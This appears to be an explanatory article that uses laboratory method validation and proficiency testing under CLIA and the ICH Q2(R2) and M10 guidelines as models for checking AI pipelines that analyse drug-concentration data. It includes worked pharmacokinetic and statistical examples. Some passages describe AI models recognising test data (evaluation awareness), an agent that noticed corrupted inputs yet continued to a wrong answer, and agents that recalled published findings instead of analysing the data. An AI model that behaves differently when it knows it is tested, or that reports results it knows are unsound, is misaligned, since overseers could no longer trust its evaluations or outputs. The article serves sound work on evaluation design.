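# Proficiency testing and method validation in regulated laboratories as models for checking AI-run analyses

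## Three laboratory regimes and the questions they answer

Method validation and proficiency testing (PT) are two ways laboratories show that their measurements are good enough to use. In method validation, a laboratory studies a method before routine use to show that it is fit for a stated purpose. In PT, an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories and grades the results they report. Both depend on known-answer samples, which are specimens or datasets whose correct result the tester knows but the analyst does not. US law requires such testing of laboratories that serve patients, and international guidelines call for related evidence from companies that develop medicines. The two procedures are also possible models for checking an AI pipeline, which is an AI model, with its prompts, tools, code and data access, that takes in scientific data and returns an analysis.

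### Why laboratories need known answers

Most laboratory results are single numbers, and a wrong number usually looks plausible. Suppose a patient's blood glucose is 5.0 mmol/L and the analyser reports 6.5. Many patients do have a glucose of 6.5, so nobody reading the report has a reason to doubt it. Even experienced staff will miss this error, though they will catch a value that no living person could have.

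Repeating a measurement does not expose a badly calibrated instrument, which will return the same wrong number twice. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) guideline *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022) gives separate formulas for accuracy and precision. Accuracy is the closeness of a result to the true or accepted value, calculated as the measured value divided by the nominal (intended) value, times 100. Precision is the closeness of repeated results to each other, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the mean, times 100. Suppose a technician adds a drug to blank plasma to make exactly 10 mg/L, and the instrument reads 11.9, 12.0, 12.0, 12.0 and 12.1. Precision is excellent at 0.6%, but accuracy is poor at 120%. A laboratory that did not know the nominal value could calculate only the precision.

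The first large demonstration of the problem came in 1946, when volunteer laboratories in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, whose results doctors relied on, ran blood chemistry and hemoglobin tests on 12 samples. W. P. Belk and F. W. Sunderman published the survey the following year. It found that 42% of the glucose results and 49% of the hemoglobin results were of insufficient quality, according to *Lessons from external quality control in laboratory medicine* (Weiss, Schellenberg and Hunfeld, 2024). *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) reports that the survey led the College of American Pathologists to set up the first voluntary proficiency testing program, and that federal law made proficiency testing compulsory for certain laboratories during the 1960s.

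### The three regimes

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) govern tests on patients in the United States. Congress passed them on 31 October 1988, and the regulations took effect in 1992 (law firm summary by Epstein Becker Green, *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations*, 2026). The current regulations cover any facility that examines material from the human body to diagnose, prevent or treat disease or to assess health (eCFR, *Laboratory Requirements*). They exempt forensic testing and research laboratories that do not report patient-specific results. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, put the number of laboratories at about 260,000 (*Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA)*, web page archived in January 2021).

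CLIA is binding law. A laboratory needs a certificate to operate, and CMS can suspend, limit or revoke that certificate or stop Medicare payments. The rules cover every stage of the work. Before reporting patient results with a new test system, a laboratory must check its accuracy, its precision and the range of values over which it works. On each day of patient testing, it must normally run control materials, including two at different concentrations if the test yields a number. It must also enrol in an approved PT program. The main exception is for "waived" tests, a legal category of tests that may be done under a lighter certificate. Laboratories holding only a certificate of waiver need not take part in PT, according to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, written by scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). For all other laboratories, PT is the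 only external measure of performance that CLIA requires.

The second regime concerns the quality of the medicine itself. ICH brings drug regulators together to agree on common technical guidelines. Its guideline Q2 dates from the mid-1990s, and the second revision, Q2(R2), appeared as ICH's *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023). It applies to the procedures manufacturers use to decide whether a batch may go on sale (release testing) and to track how the product changes in storage (stability testing). Typical questions are whether a tablet labelled 50 mg contains 50 mg, or how much of an impurity it has picked up after a year on a shelf. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the revision in March 2024, according to ECA Academy's *FDA publishes Q2(R2) and Q14 Guidelines* (2024), and it took effect in the European Union on 14 June 2024, according to EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Validation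 of analytical procedures* (2024).

The third regime, ICH M10, covers the measurement of drugs and their breakdown products in blood, plasma, urine and tissue. It applies to certain animal studies and all phases of clinical trials when the results are meant to support a regulator's decision. It does not cover biomarkers, and companies may choose their own level of rigour for exploratory studies that no regulator will rely on. ICH adopted M10 on 24 May 2022, and the FDA issued it that November. ECA Academy's *ICH M10 Guideline on Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* gives 21 January 2023 as the date M10 came into effect in the European Union.

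Neither ICH document is binding in the way CLIA is. FDA's *M10 Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022) describes its contents as recommendations, and both guidelines accept other approaches if the company justifies them scientifically. Their practical force comes from the application for approval, in which the company must submit its validation data to the regulator and defend any departure from the guideline.

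An AI pipeline that only analyses data falls largely outside these regimes. Epstein Becker Green describe a general consensus, based on CMS guidance, that facilities which process laboratory data without handling specimens are not subject to CLIA. In July 2026 CMS and the CDC asked for public comment on whether such "data-only" facilities should need certification, and on how laboratories verify the performance of AI tools. The request does not itself change any rule, but the rules may change. Comments closed on 14 September, and *CLIA’s future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) reports that the College of American Pathologists was among those who addressed AI. M10 deals with how a laboratory obtains a drug concentration, and covers little of what a statistician or software later calculates from it.

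### An example pipeline and a known answer

That later calculation is a convenient one for trying the laboratory checks on an AI system. For example, an AI agent might receive tables of drug concentrations in blood samples taken at several times after a dose. For each person, it would return the total exposure (the area under the curve of concentration against time, or AUC), the peak concentration and the half-life (the time the concentration takes to fall by half). Drug developers use these quantities to choose doses and compare two versions of a medicine.

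A tester can make a known answer for this pipeline by simulation. Take a dose of 100 mg injected into a vein, so that all of it reaches the blood, and a clearance of 5 L/h. Clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of drug in each hour. At any moment the body removes drug at a rate equal to clearance times concentration. Adding up that removal over all time gives clearance times AUC, and since all of the drug eventually leaves, this total must equal the dose. Therefore:

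AUC = dose / clearance = 100 mg / (5 L/h) = 20 mg·h/L

The argument assumes that clearance stays constant, and it needs nothing else about the drug. To produce an actual table, the tester also has to choose the volume through which the drug spreads. With 50 L and instant mixing, the concentration starts at 100/50 = 2 mg/L, which is the peak. It then falls exponentially at a rate of 5/50 = 0.1 per hour, which gives a half-life of 6.9 hours. The simulated table looks like this:

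| Hours after dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration (mg/L) | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.64 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The pipeline gets the table and the dose. The file has to omit the clearance, because otherwise the pipeline could divide the dose by the clearance to get the AUC without analysing the data.

Now suppose the pipeline joins the points with straight lines, adds up the area beneath them, and extrapolates the tail beyond 24 hours. It will return 20.6, about 3% too high, because the straight lines run slightly above a falling curve. A version of the method that allows for the curvature returns 20.0. If the pipeline forgets the tail, it returns 18.8, about 6% too low. All of these are believable exposures for a drug, and a reader who saw only the output could not tell which one contained the mistake. The known answer settles it, provided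 the tester has also fixed an acceptance criterion, the limit that a result must meet to pass. With a limit of 5% either way, 20.6 passes and 18.8 fails. (The 5% is only for illustration. A sensible limit depends on what the exposure figure is for.)

Simulated answers are easy to produce, and the tester can draw a new dose, clearance and volume for every test. But real tables are messier, with missed blood draws, late samples that fall below what the instrument can measure, and times typed in the wrong column. Laboratories have long had the same trouble with physical samples. MLO explains that freeze-drying and preservatives can make proficiency testing material behave differently from fresh patient specimens. A test sample that behaves in a method as a real sample would is called commutable. A clean exponential curve probably isn't commutable for many AI pipelines, since handling messy data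 is a large part of what they do.

### Four questions

The laboratory regimes contain several kinds of check because a good result on one leaves other kinds of failure open.

Method validation tests whether a method is fit for its purpose. Laboratories do this before routine use, and under both ICH guidelines they should write down the procedure in advance. Under Q2(R2), the protocol should state the intended purpose, the properties under study and the criteria for each. For the example pipeline, the purpose might be "AUC, peak and half-life after a single injected dose, from at least six blood samples". A pass would not show whether the pipeline works for tablets, where the drug enters the blood gradually and the peak comes later.

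A validated method can still fail on a particular day because a reagent spoils or an operator makes a mistake. Laboratories therefore place known-answer samples, called quality control (QC) samples, in the same batch as the real ones and use the results to decide whether to accept the batch. An AI pipeline can also fail after validation, for instance when the provider updates the model or a hospital sends its tables in a new format. M10 adds incurred sample reanalysis, in which the laboratory measures a share of the real study samples again on another day to see whether the results repeat. Reanalysis does not directly measure accuracy, because nobody knows the true values of those samples, but it does test the method on real material.

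Laboratories usually prepare their own validation and QC samples, so one error can affect both the test and the answer. To guard against one form of this error, ICH M10 recommends that laboratories prepare QC samples and calibration standards from separate stock solutions, unless they have verified the preparation and stability of a shared one. If a shared stock were 20% too weak, the instrument would be calibrated wrongly, but the QC samples would still appear correct. In software, a tester who simulates the tables with a faulty function that the pipeline also calls will likewise see perfect agreement.

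In PT, an outside program checks whether a laboratory's results match those of other laboratories. For most substances on the CLIA list, the program sends five samples three times a year. Matching results can still be wrong, because CLIA allows the assigned value (the result graded as correct) to be an average of participants' results, often within a peer group that uses similar instruments. Peterson and colleagues point out that a whole group of methods can then share a bias without any participant failing. AI pipelines built on the same few models could similarly share errors, which is a reason to check them against simulated answers rather than by a vote among pipelines.

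The last question is whether the laboratory would do as well if it did not know it was being tested. The table lists all four questions, each with a counterpart for the example pipeline. These counterparts are analogies, and none of the three regimes prescribes them.

| Question | Laboratory check | Where it appears | Counterpart for an AI pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the method fit for its purpose? | Method validation | Q2(R2), M10, CLIA | Before first use, run the pipeline on many simulated studies of the intended kind, with limits for AUC, peak and half-life fixed beforehand |
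| Did this batch work? | QC samples; in M10 also incurred sample reanalysis | M10, CLIA | Put known tables into every job and hold back the results if they fail; run a share of the real tables twice |
| Does this laboratory match others? | PT; in M10, cross validation when a study uses several laboratories or methods | CLIA, M10 | An outside body sends the same tables to many pipelines and grades the answers |
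| Would it do as well if it did not know it was tested? | Blind test | Outside the routine CLIA rounds | Send known tables through the normal channel as ordinary work and compare the results with those from announced tests |

### Declared tests and blind tests

Here, a blind test is one disguised as routine work, so the analyst does not know it is a test. A declared test is one the analyst recognises as a test without knowing the answer. People sometimes call declared tests blind too, because the analyst does not know the sample's correct value.

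Laboratories know which samples in a CLIA round are tests, but the correct values are hidden from them. They have to know because federal regulations (eCFR) require the person who ran the samples and the laboratory director to sign a statement that they treated the samples like patient specimens. The samples are also recognizable. Peterson and colleagues mention unusual containers and labels, freeze-dried material that staff must first dissolve, and the flag that a laboratory often has to set in its computer system to avoid creating a record for a nonexistent patient.

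Knowing which samples are PT samples matters if laboratories treat them differently. Before CLIA, according to anecdotal reports that Peterson and colleagues cite, some laboratories measured PT samples several times and reported the average, gave them to their best analyst, or compared answers with another laboratory before submitting results. CLIA prohibits all of this, but the signed statement is weak evidence that laboratories comply. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent portions of the same blood samples to certified laboratories both openly as PT samples and in disguise. The disguised samples produced unacceptable results about four times as often, although most of the differences were too small to matter clinically.

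When a laboratory uses a conventional instrument such as a mass spectrometer, only the staff can know that a sample is a test. An AI pipeline can also read the file name, the column headings and any comments left in the data, and the AI model inside it may recognise a test from these cues, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The simulated table above would therefore be a poor blind test. Its dose is a round number, its sampling times are exact, and its concentrations fall along a perfect exponential curve, unlike those measured in real patients.

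## Validating a method before use under ICH Q2

The ICH guideline Q2(R2) divides "fit for purpose" into performance characteristics, such as accuracy and precision, that matter for any measuring method. For each one, ICH recommends a type of experiment, usually with a minimum amount of data. Most of the characteristics have a fairly direct counterpart for an AI pipeline, but the recommended amounts of data apply less well. They suit an instrument whose every result is slightly off, while an AI agent may be right many times in a row and then badly wrong.

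### Writing the requirement first

A laboratory must decide how accurate a method needs to be before it can judge whether the method is accurate enough. ICH's companion guideline Q14 covers this earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), describes an "analytical target profile", which states what the method is for and sets limits for accuracy, precision and other characteristics before anyone chooses an instrument. The profile then guides the choice of technology and later supplies the acceptance criteria for validation. Companies may still develop methods in the traditional way, without a profile.

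Q14 illustrates the idea with an invented drug, sakuratinib. The manufacturer has to measure six impurities that differ from the drug only in the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms. For five of them, the specification allows at most 0.1% each, and the profile accepts an average recovery (the amount measured as a percentage of the amount added) of 80% to 120%. The range can be this wide because a 20% error at the 0.1% limit is only 0.02% of the drug substance, which the example treats as too little to affect the decision to release a batch. The sixth impurity may reach 0.5%, and its recovery limits are tighter, at 90% to 110%.

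A profile for the example pipeline might require an AUC within 5% of the true value after a single injected dose of a drug with a half-life between 2 and 24 hours, and gross errors in fewer than 5% of tables. It would not mention an AI model. A developer who writes the profile first is more likely to notice that a short conventional program might meet the same requirements.

### Which tests need which evidence

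Not every test needs every kind of evidence. ICH distinguishes tests of identity (is this the right substance?), measurements of how much of an impurity is present, limit tests that only show whether an impurity is above or below a threshold, and assays, which measure the content or potency of the product. Laboratories normally study the following:

| Characteristic | Identity | Amount of impurity | Impurity limit test | Assay |
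|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lower end of the range | No | Quantitation limit | Detection limit | No |
| Accuracy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeatability and intermediate precision | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Robustness is missing from the table because laboratories usually study it earlier, while they develop the method.

The example pipeline returns quantities, so it resembles an assay. A pipeline that reports whether a DNA sample carries a particular mutation is closer to an identity test. To validate it, the tester would mostly need samples with the mutation, samples without it, and samples with similar but harmless variants.

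### Specificity and selectivity

A method is specific if it measures the intended substance unequivocally. Selectivity is the degree to which a method can measure a substance in a mixture without interference from similar ones. For an identity test, ICH recommends showing that the result is positive for samples that contain the substance and negative for samples that don't, including closely related materials. For an assay, the laboratory can add impurities to the product and check that the result stays the same. It can also stress the product physically or chemically to produce realistic breakdown products. If the impurities are unavailable, the laboratory can compare its results with those of an "orthogonal" procedure, ideally one that uses a different measurement principle.

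For an AI pipeline, extra files are the equivalent of interfering substances. The tester runs the pipeline on a folder that holds only the right table, then runs it again after adding a table for another drug or an outdated copy of the same data. The AUC should still be 20 mg·h/L. If someone has scrambled the concentrations in the only table, however, no AUC is correct, and the pipeline should pass only if it reports the problem and withholds a result.

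### Range and response

The range is the interval between the lowest and highest results for which the method has suitable response, accuracy and precision. The response is suitable if the signal depends on the amount of substance in a known mathematical way. For an assay, ICH suggests a range of 80% to 120% of the declared content, or 40 to 60 mg for a 50 mg tablet. For an impurity, the suggested range is from the level at which companies must report it to 120% of the permitted maximum.

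When the response should be linear, the laboratory measures at least five concentrations and fits a straight line. It reports the slope, intercept and correlation coefficient. It should also check the distances between the points and the line for patterns, because a slightly curved response can still produce a high correlation. Some methods naturally have a curved response, including many immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance and have an S-shaped response. For these methods, the laboratory needs to fit a suitable curve instead, and the final results must still be proportional to the true values.

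The example pipeline shows why the range matters, because testing it only on the original table would miss two problems. The straight-line method of calculating the AUC passed the 5% limit on that table, where the clearance was 5 L/h. If the clearance rises to 15 L/h and nothing else changes, the half-life drops to 2.3 hours and the concentration falls more steeply between blood samples. The method then gives an AUC of 7.11 instead of the true 6.67, which is 6.7% too high and fails the limit. At a clearance of 1 L/h, the half-life is 35 hours and 62% of the AUC lies beyond the last sample at 24 hours, so the result depends mainly on extrapolation.

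### Accuracy

Laboratories can demonstrate accuracy by measuring a reference material of known purity, by adding a known amount of the substance to a mixture of all the other ingredients (a spiking study), or by comparing their results with those of an orthogonal procedure of known accuracy. ICH gives the example of nine determinations, three at each of three concentrations. Each must go through the full procedure, including sample preparation. The laboratory reports the average recovery, or the average difference from the true value, with a confidence interval that should be compatible with the acceptance criterion.

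Suppose the nine recoveries average 99.4% with a standard deviation of 1.3%. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.306 × 1.3/√9, or 1.0 percentage point, on either side of the average (2.306 is the t distribution value for nine results). The interval from 98.4% to 100.4% fits inside a limit of 98% to 102%. With a standard deviation of 3%, the interval would run from 97.1% to 101.7%, and the same average would no longer be convincing because the interval extends below 98%.

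The equivalent test for the pipeline uses simulated tables at low, middle and high clearance. It also has to cover the full procedure, so the pipeline must find the file, read the units and choose the calculation itself. Testing the AUC function alone would skip the steps where an AI model is most likely to make a mistake. For real patient tables with no known AUC, a conventional program that an expert has checked can serve as the orthogonal procedure.

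### Repeatability and intermediate precision

Repeatability is precision under the same conditions over a short time. ICH recommends at least nine determinations across the range, or at least six at the normal test concentration. With only six results and normally distributed errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

Intermediate precision covers variation within one laboratory, typically across days, analysts, equipment and environmental conditions. The laboratory can vary several of these at once in a planned experiment instead of studying each separately. ICH also defines reproducibility, which is precision between laboratories, but regulators do not usually require it in an application.

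A conventional program normally returns the same AUC each time it reads the same table, so its repeatability is hardly worth testing, but an AI model's answers can vary. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a realistic task for a junior analyst, which was to combine 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, identify reappointments, and estimate how the reappointment rate varied with the number of appointments. They ran each combination of model, prompting style and temperature (a setting that controls randomness) ten times, for 480 attempts in all. The estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign, and some settings gave different answers across attempts even at temperature zero. Most estimates would still have led to the conclusion that there was no significant relationship, but a few would not.

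The estimates also fell into distinct clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace to choices in data preparation, such as how the code sorted records or treated missing values. A standard deviation describes such results poorly, because there may be no estimates near the average. The models they tested had no chance to run their code and correct mistakes, so an agent that checks its own work might produce a different pattern.

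In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and measured consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, so accuracy must be measured as well. Consistency was low for all the models, although the tasks were web research and customer service rather than scientific analysis.

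For an AI-run analysis, a test of intermediate precision would still vary the day, but it would vary prompts and model versions instead of analysts and equipment. A tester could run the same tables under all twelve combinations of two model versions, three wordings of the instructions and two dates. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of this kind, in which four models analysed three datasets under five prompts, in nearly 5,000 runs. The prompts ranged from one describing the hypothesis as implausible to one openly encouraging the agent to hunt for a supporting analysis. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the second of these prompts than under the first, depending on the dataset.

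No competent laboratory would count the second of those instructions as normal variation between analysts. A fairer comparison is between prompts that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and Bertran and colleagues found a modest difference between those. The choice of model also shifted the conclusions, considerably on two of the three datasets.

### Detection and quantitation limits

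The detection limit is the lowest amount that a method can detect, though not necessarily measure. The quantitation limit is the lowest amount that it can measure with suitable accuracy and precision. ICH gives a formula for each:

detection limit = 3.3σ / S

quantitation limit = 10σ / S

Here σ is the standard deviation of the signal, which the laboratory can estimate from blank samples, and S is the slope of the calibration line, the change in signal per unit of concentration. If the blank signal has a standard deviation of 2 units and the slope is 50 units per mg/L, the detection limit is 0.13 mg/L and the quantitation limit is 0.4 mg/L.

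The factor 3.3 corresponds to 5% false alarms and 5% misses if the noise is normally distributed. A laboratory that declares the substance present whenever the signal is more than 1.645σ above the average blank will raise a false alarm on 5% of blanks. It will miss 5% of samples containing the substance if their average signal is another 1.645σ above that threshold, and 2 × 1.645 is about 3.3. At 10σ the noise is a tenth of the signal, so a single measurement has a relative standard deviation of about 10%.

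Laboratories may estimate the detection and quantitation limits by visual evaluation or from a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 to 1 for detection and 10 to 1 for quantitation. They need the quantitation limit to measure small amounts of an impurity and the detection limit for a limit test. An ordinary assay needs neither, because the sample, such as a 50 mg tablet, contains far more drug than the smallest amount the instrument can measure.

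AI pipelines need detection and quantitation limits when they look for small effects. Suppose the example pipeline compares exposure between two versions of a medicine. The tester can run it on simulated "blank" studies, in which the two versions are identical, and measure how much the reported difference varies. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, and the reported difference rises one for one with the true difference, the detection limit is 6.6 percentage points and the quantitation limit is 20. The calculation fails if the pipeline usually reports zero but occasionally reports a large difference that does not exist, because the standard deviation describes neither behaviour. ICH recommends confirming a calculated quantitation limit on samples at or near it, a step that matters more than the formula for an AI pipeline.

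### Robustness

Robustness is a method's ability to meet its criteria during normal use. Laboratories test it by deliberately changing conditions, such as the temperature or flow rate of a chromatography column, and by checking that prepared samples and reagents remain stable throughout the analysis. There is no fixed number of determinations. EMA's text of Q14 recommends varying the conditions most likely to affect the result, and a laboratory that has tested robustness during development need not repeat the tests in validation.

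For the pipeline, the tester might rename a column, reverse the order of the rows, write decimals with commas or reword the instructions. None of this changes the correct AUC. Rabanser and colleagues tried similar changes on their two sets of tasks. Most models performed well when tools failed at random or when names and data formats changed, but models varied widely in their sensitivity to rewording. The good results on formats may partly reflect easy tests, since the researchers note that they tried only some of the changes agents encounter in practice.

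### Corrupted files, decoys and padded prompts in BioAgent Bench

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on ten bioinformatics tasks closer to laboratory work, such as finding the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in a family's sequencing data. Under normal conditions, the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, completed every step of every task. But completion is weaker evidence than accuracy, and the AI model that graded the runs was told to prioritize completing the pipeline over getting correct results.

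The researchers then disturbed each task in three ways, ran each disturbed version once, and inspected the logs by hand. They corrupted input files, added decoy files that the agent should have ignored, and padded the prompt with roughly 800 to 1,900 words of related but useless background. In Q2 terms, the corrupted and decoy files test selectivity. The padding tests robustness, although it is a much larger change than a laboratory would normally make.

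The agent detected the corruption in seven of the ten tasks. In six of those, the researchers had replaced about 90% of the letters in the DNA or RNA sequences with "N", which stands for an unknown base, and in the seventh they had changed every entry in a data matrix to 777. The agent missed three subtler corruptions: a table of gene activity with uninformative constant values, genomes with 1,600 extra letters inserted, and scrambled information about the family members in the cystic fibrosis task. In the cystic fibrosis task, it carried on and produced a wrong answer. Real data errors are more likely to resemble the three it missed, so seven out of ten probably overstates how well the agent would detect them.

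In at least four of the seven tasks, the agent noticed the problem but wrongly continued, for example by downloading other reference data. These runs would have passed an acceptance criterion that required only a warning.

The agent wrongly used the decoys in two tasks. In one, it collected every file whose name had a certain ending and so included the genome of an unrelated bacterium. In the other, it chose a virus database for a study of bacteria.

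With the padded prompts, completion fell by 28 percentage points on average, but the change varied widely between tasks. Completion fell by 100 points in three tasks, did not change in three others, and rose by 75 points in one. Irrelevant text is unlikely to have helped that much. One run per task is not enough to separate the effect of the padding from ordinary variation between runs, and Fa and colleagues call the robustness results suggestive.

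They measured that ordinary variation separately, by running nine of the tasks four times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They compared lists of items, such as genes, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The index ranged from 0 in one task to 1 in two others. The paper gives a mean of 0.43, although the nine values it lists average 0.48. Numerical results had a mean correlation of 0.73, but that mean includes only items that appeared in all four runs, so it leaves out the worst disagreements.

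One of the two tasks with perfect agreement was to measure gene activity from clean, simulated data. The four runs used three different combinations of software settings and still reached the same answer, but the choice of settings might matter on real samples. This is the problem of commutability again, and a tester who relied on such a task would overestimate the pipeline's precision.

### Procedures whose calibration is a model

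The 2023 revision of Q2 added advice on multivariate procedures, which use a statistical model to calculate a result from many input variables. A common example uses near-infrared light to measure the drug in a tablet without dissolving it. The instrument records how much light the tablet absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths, and a model converts this spectrum into drug content. The laboratory builds the model from tablets whose drug content it has measured with a reference procedure. That procedure should perform at least as well as the laboratory expects the new one to.

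ICH describes two phases. In development, the laboratory fits the model to a calibration set and tunes it with internal tests. In validation, it applies the finished model to independent samples, which were not used in the calibration. The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean square error of prediction, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and reference values for the independent samples. If this error is comparable to the acceptable error on the calibration samples, the model is accurate enough on new ones. A much larger error suggests overfitting, where the model has learned accidental features of its calibration set.

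For an AI pipeline, the calibration set includes the model's training data and every example the developer looked at while adjusting the prompt. A test table drawn from either is not independent. Bertran and colleagues met this problem in pilot runs with a well-known dataset on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Some agents recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data. Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, so newly simulated tables are safer than public ones.

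Even an independent validation set tests a method only under the conditions it includes. In ICH's near-infrared example, measurements are sensitive to changes in tablet composition beyond the variation in the calibration set. EMA's text of Q14 therefore describes routine checks of whether each new sample resembles those used to build the model. An AI pipeline could similarly use a conventional program to reject tables with, for example, fewer samples or longer half-lives than any in the validation study.

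Q14 mentions that machine learning, including neural networks, could follow similar principles, but does not go into detail. The European Union's draft Annex 22, covered in the next section, deals directly with AI models in medicines manufacturing.

### Gross errors and the number of runs

The analogy is weakest in how errors are distributed. An instrument's results usually scatter around some value, so nine determinations give a fair estimate of the typical error size. An AI pipeline might instead calculate the AUC exactly nine times out of ten, then on the tenth read concentrations in nanograms per millilitre as micrograms per millilitre and return 20,000 mg·h/L instead of 20.

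If each run independently has a 10% chance of this mistake, the probability that all nine runs avoid it is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If they do, the laboratory would calculate a recovery of exactly 100%, a standard deviation of zero and a zero-width confidence interval. If the mistake occurs once, the average recovery is 11,200%, which is not close to the result of any run. It is better to count gross errors separately and calculate accuracy and precision from the remaining results.

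The 10% rate and the factor of 1,000 are illustrations. Cui and Alexander found that answers from separate runs fall into different clusters, which is evidence for irregular errors, but they reported no thousandfold errors. Laboratories make gross errors too, such as swapping two tubes. Validation is not expected to find them all, so laboratories also run known samples in every batch to have another chance of finding them.

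The number of runs needed to rule out a given error rate is easy to derive. Let p be the probability of a gross error in one run. The probability of n independent runs without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n large enough that, if the error rate were as high as p, a clean record would occur at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

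For p = 5%, this is −2.996/−0.0513 = 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs. For p = 1%, it is 298.1, so the tester needs 299. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. The last column of the table gives the chance that a good pipeline, with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, would complete the runs without a failure.

| Error rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Clean runs needed | Chance that a pipeline with a 0.1% error rate passes |
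|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 97% |
| 5% | 59 | 94% |
| 1% | 299 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% |

A demanding test therefore rejects many pipelines that are nearly good enough. The tester can reject fewer of them by allowing one failure, but ruling out a 5% error rate then takes 93 runs instead of 59. The tester has to choose between the two designs before the study starts. Extending a 59-run study only after seeing a failure gives the pipeline two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

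The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), does not work here because it uses the observed failure rate for p. After 59 runs with no failures, that rate is zero, so the error bar is also zero. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* rightly warns that methods based on the central limit theorem, which justifies this formula for large samples, usually give error bars that are far too small on small test sets.

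### Why repeats do not count as new datasets

The formula assumes independent runs, and it bounds the error rate only for the kind of run that the tester sampled. Suppose the pipeline always fails when a patient has missed a blood draw, and one real table in five has such a gap. The tester runs the pipeline 59 times on one complete table, and it passes every time. The tester can conclude that random failures on that table are rare, but learns nothing about tables with gaps. A random sample of 59 tables from real work would almost certainly include several with gaps.

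The same point holds for average scores. Let B be the variance between datasets, which arises because some are harder than others, and W the variance between runs on the same dataset. With m datasets and r runs on each, the variance of the average score is

B/m + W/(m × r)

More runs shrink only the second term. With a single dataset, the variance never falls below B, however often the tester repeats the analysis.

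The balance between B and W depends on the task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for language models. *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, describes two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%. Compared with questions about logical fallacies, word problems about small tables gave more consistent results when a model repeated the same question, but results varied more from one question to the next. Repeats would therefore add less information for the table problems.

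A rough conversion is possible. If ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between datasets, B/(B + W), then m datasets with r runs each are worth about

m × r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent results. Six datasets with ten runs each make 60 runs, but with ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 11. If ρ is 1, they are worth six. To claim an error rate below 5% across tables, the tester should therefore run the pipeline on 59 different tables, once each, and draw them at random from the kind of work it will do. If the tables come from a simulator, the claim covers only the kinds of table that the simulator can produce.

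Switching to another AI model does not guarantee independence either. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares AI analyses of the red-card data with 29 analyses by human teams. The human conclusions were spread fairly evenly from weak to strong, while the AI conclusions formed two tight clusters. In a social science study with many analysts, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) identifies 32 analytical decisions that human teams made but neither of two AI agents ever did. Both agents also favoured the simplest form of regression, using it in 84% and 60% of their models, compared with 8% of the human models. When a shared preference like this is wrong for the data, every run can repeat the same mistake.

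## What draft European and US rules ask of AI models in medicines work

Regulators in Europe and the United States have also drafted guidance on AI models. The European draft, Annex 22, would become part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards companies must meet when they make medicines. The US draft, from the FDA, covers AI results that support regulatory decisions about a drug. The two differ most on models that can give different outputs for the same input. The European draft would exclude these models from critical work, while the FDA draft excludes no type of model.

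### Annex 22 as a validation study

EMA's GMP inspectors wrote the six-page draft of *Annex 22* with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of medicines inspectorates. The draft applies to models that have learned from data and have "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example would be a camera system that accepts or rejects filled vials.

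The manufacturer first describes the model's intended use, including the data it will receive and all common and rare variations in those data. An expert in the manufacturing process is responsible for the description, which needs approval before acceptance testing begins. The description serves much the same purpose as the analytical target profile in Q14. Where relevant, the manufacturer also divides the inputs into subgroups, such as by factory, equipment or type of defect.

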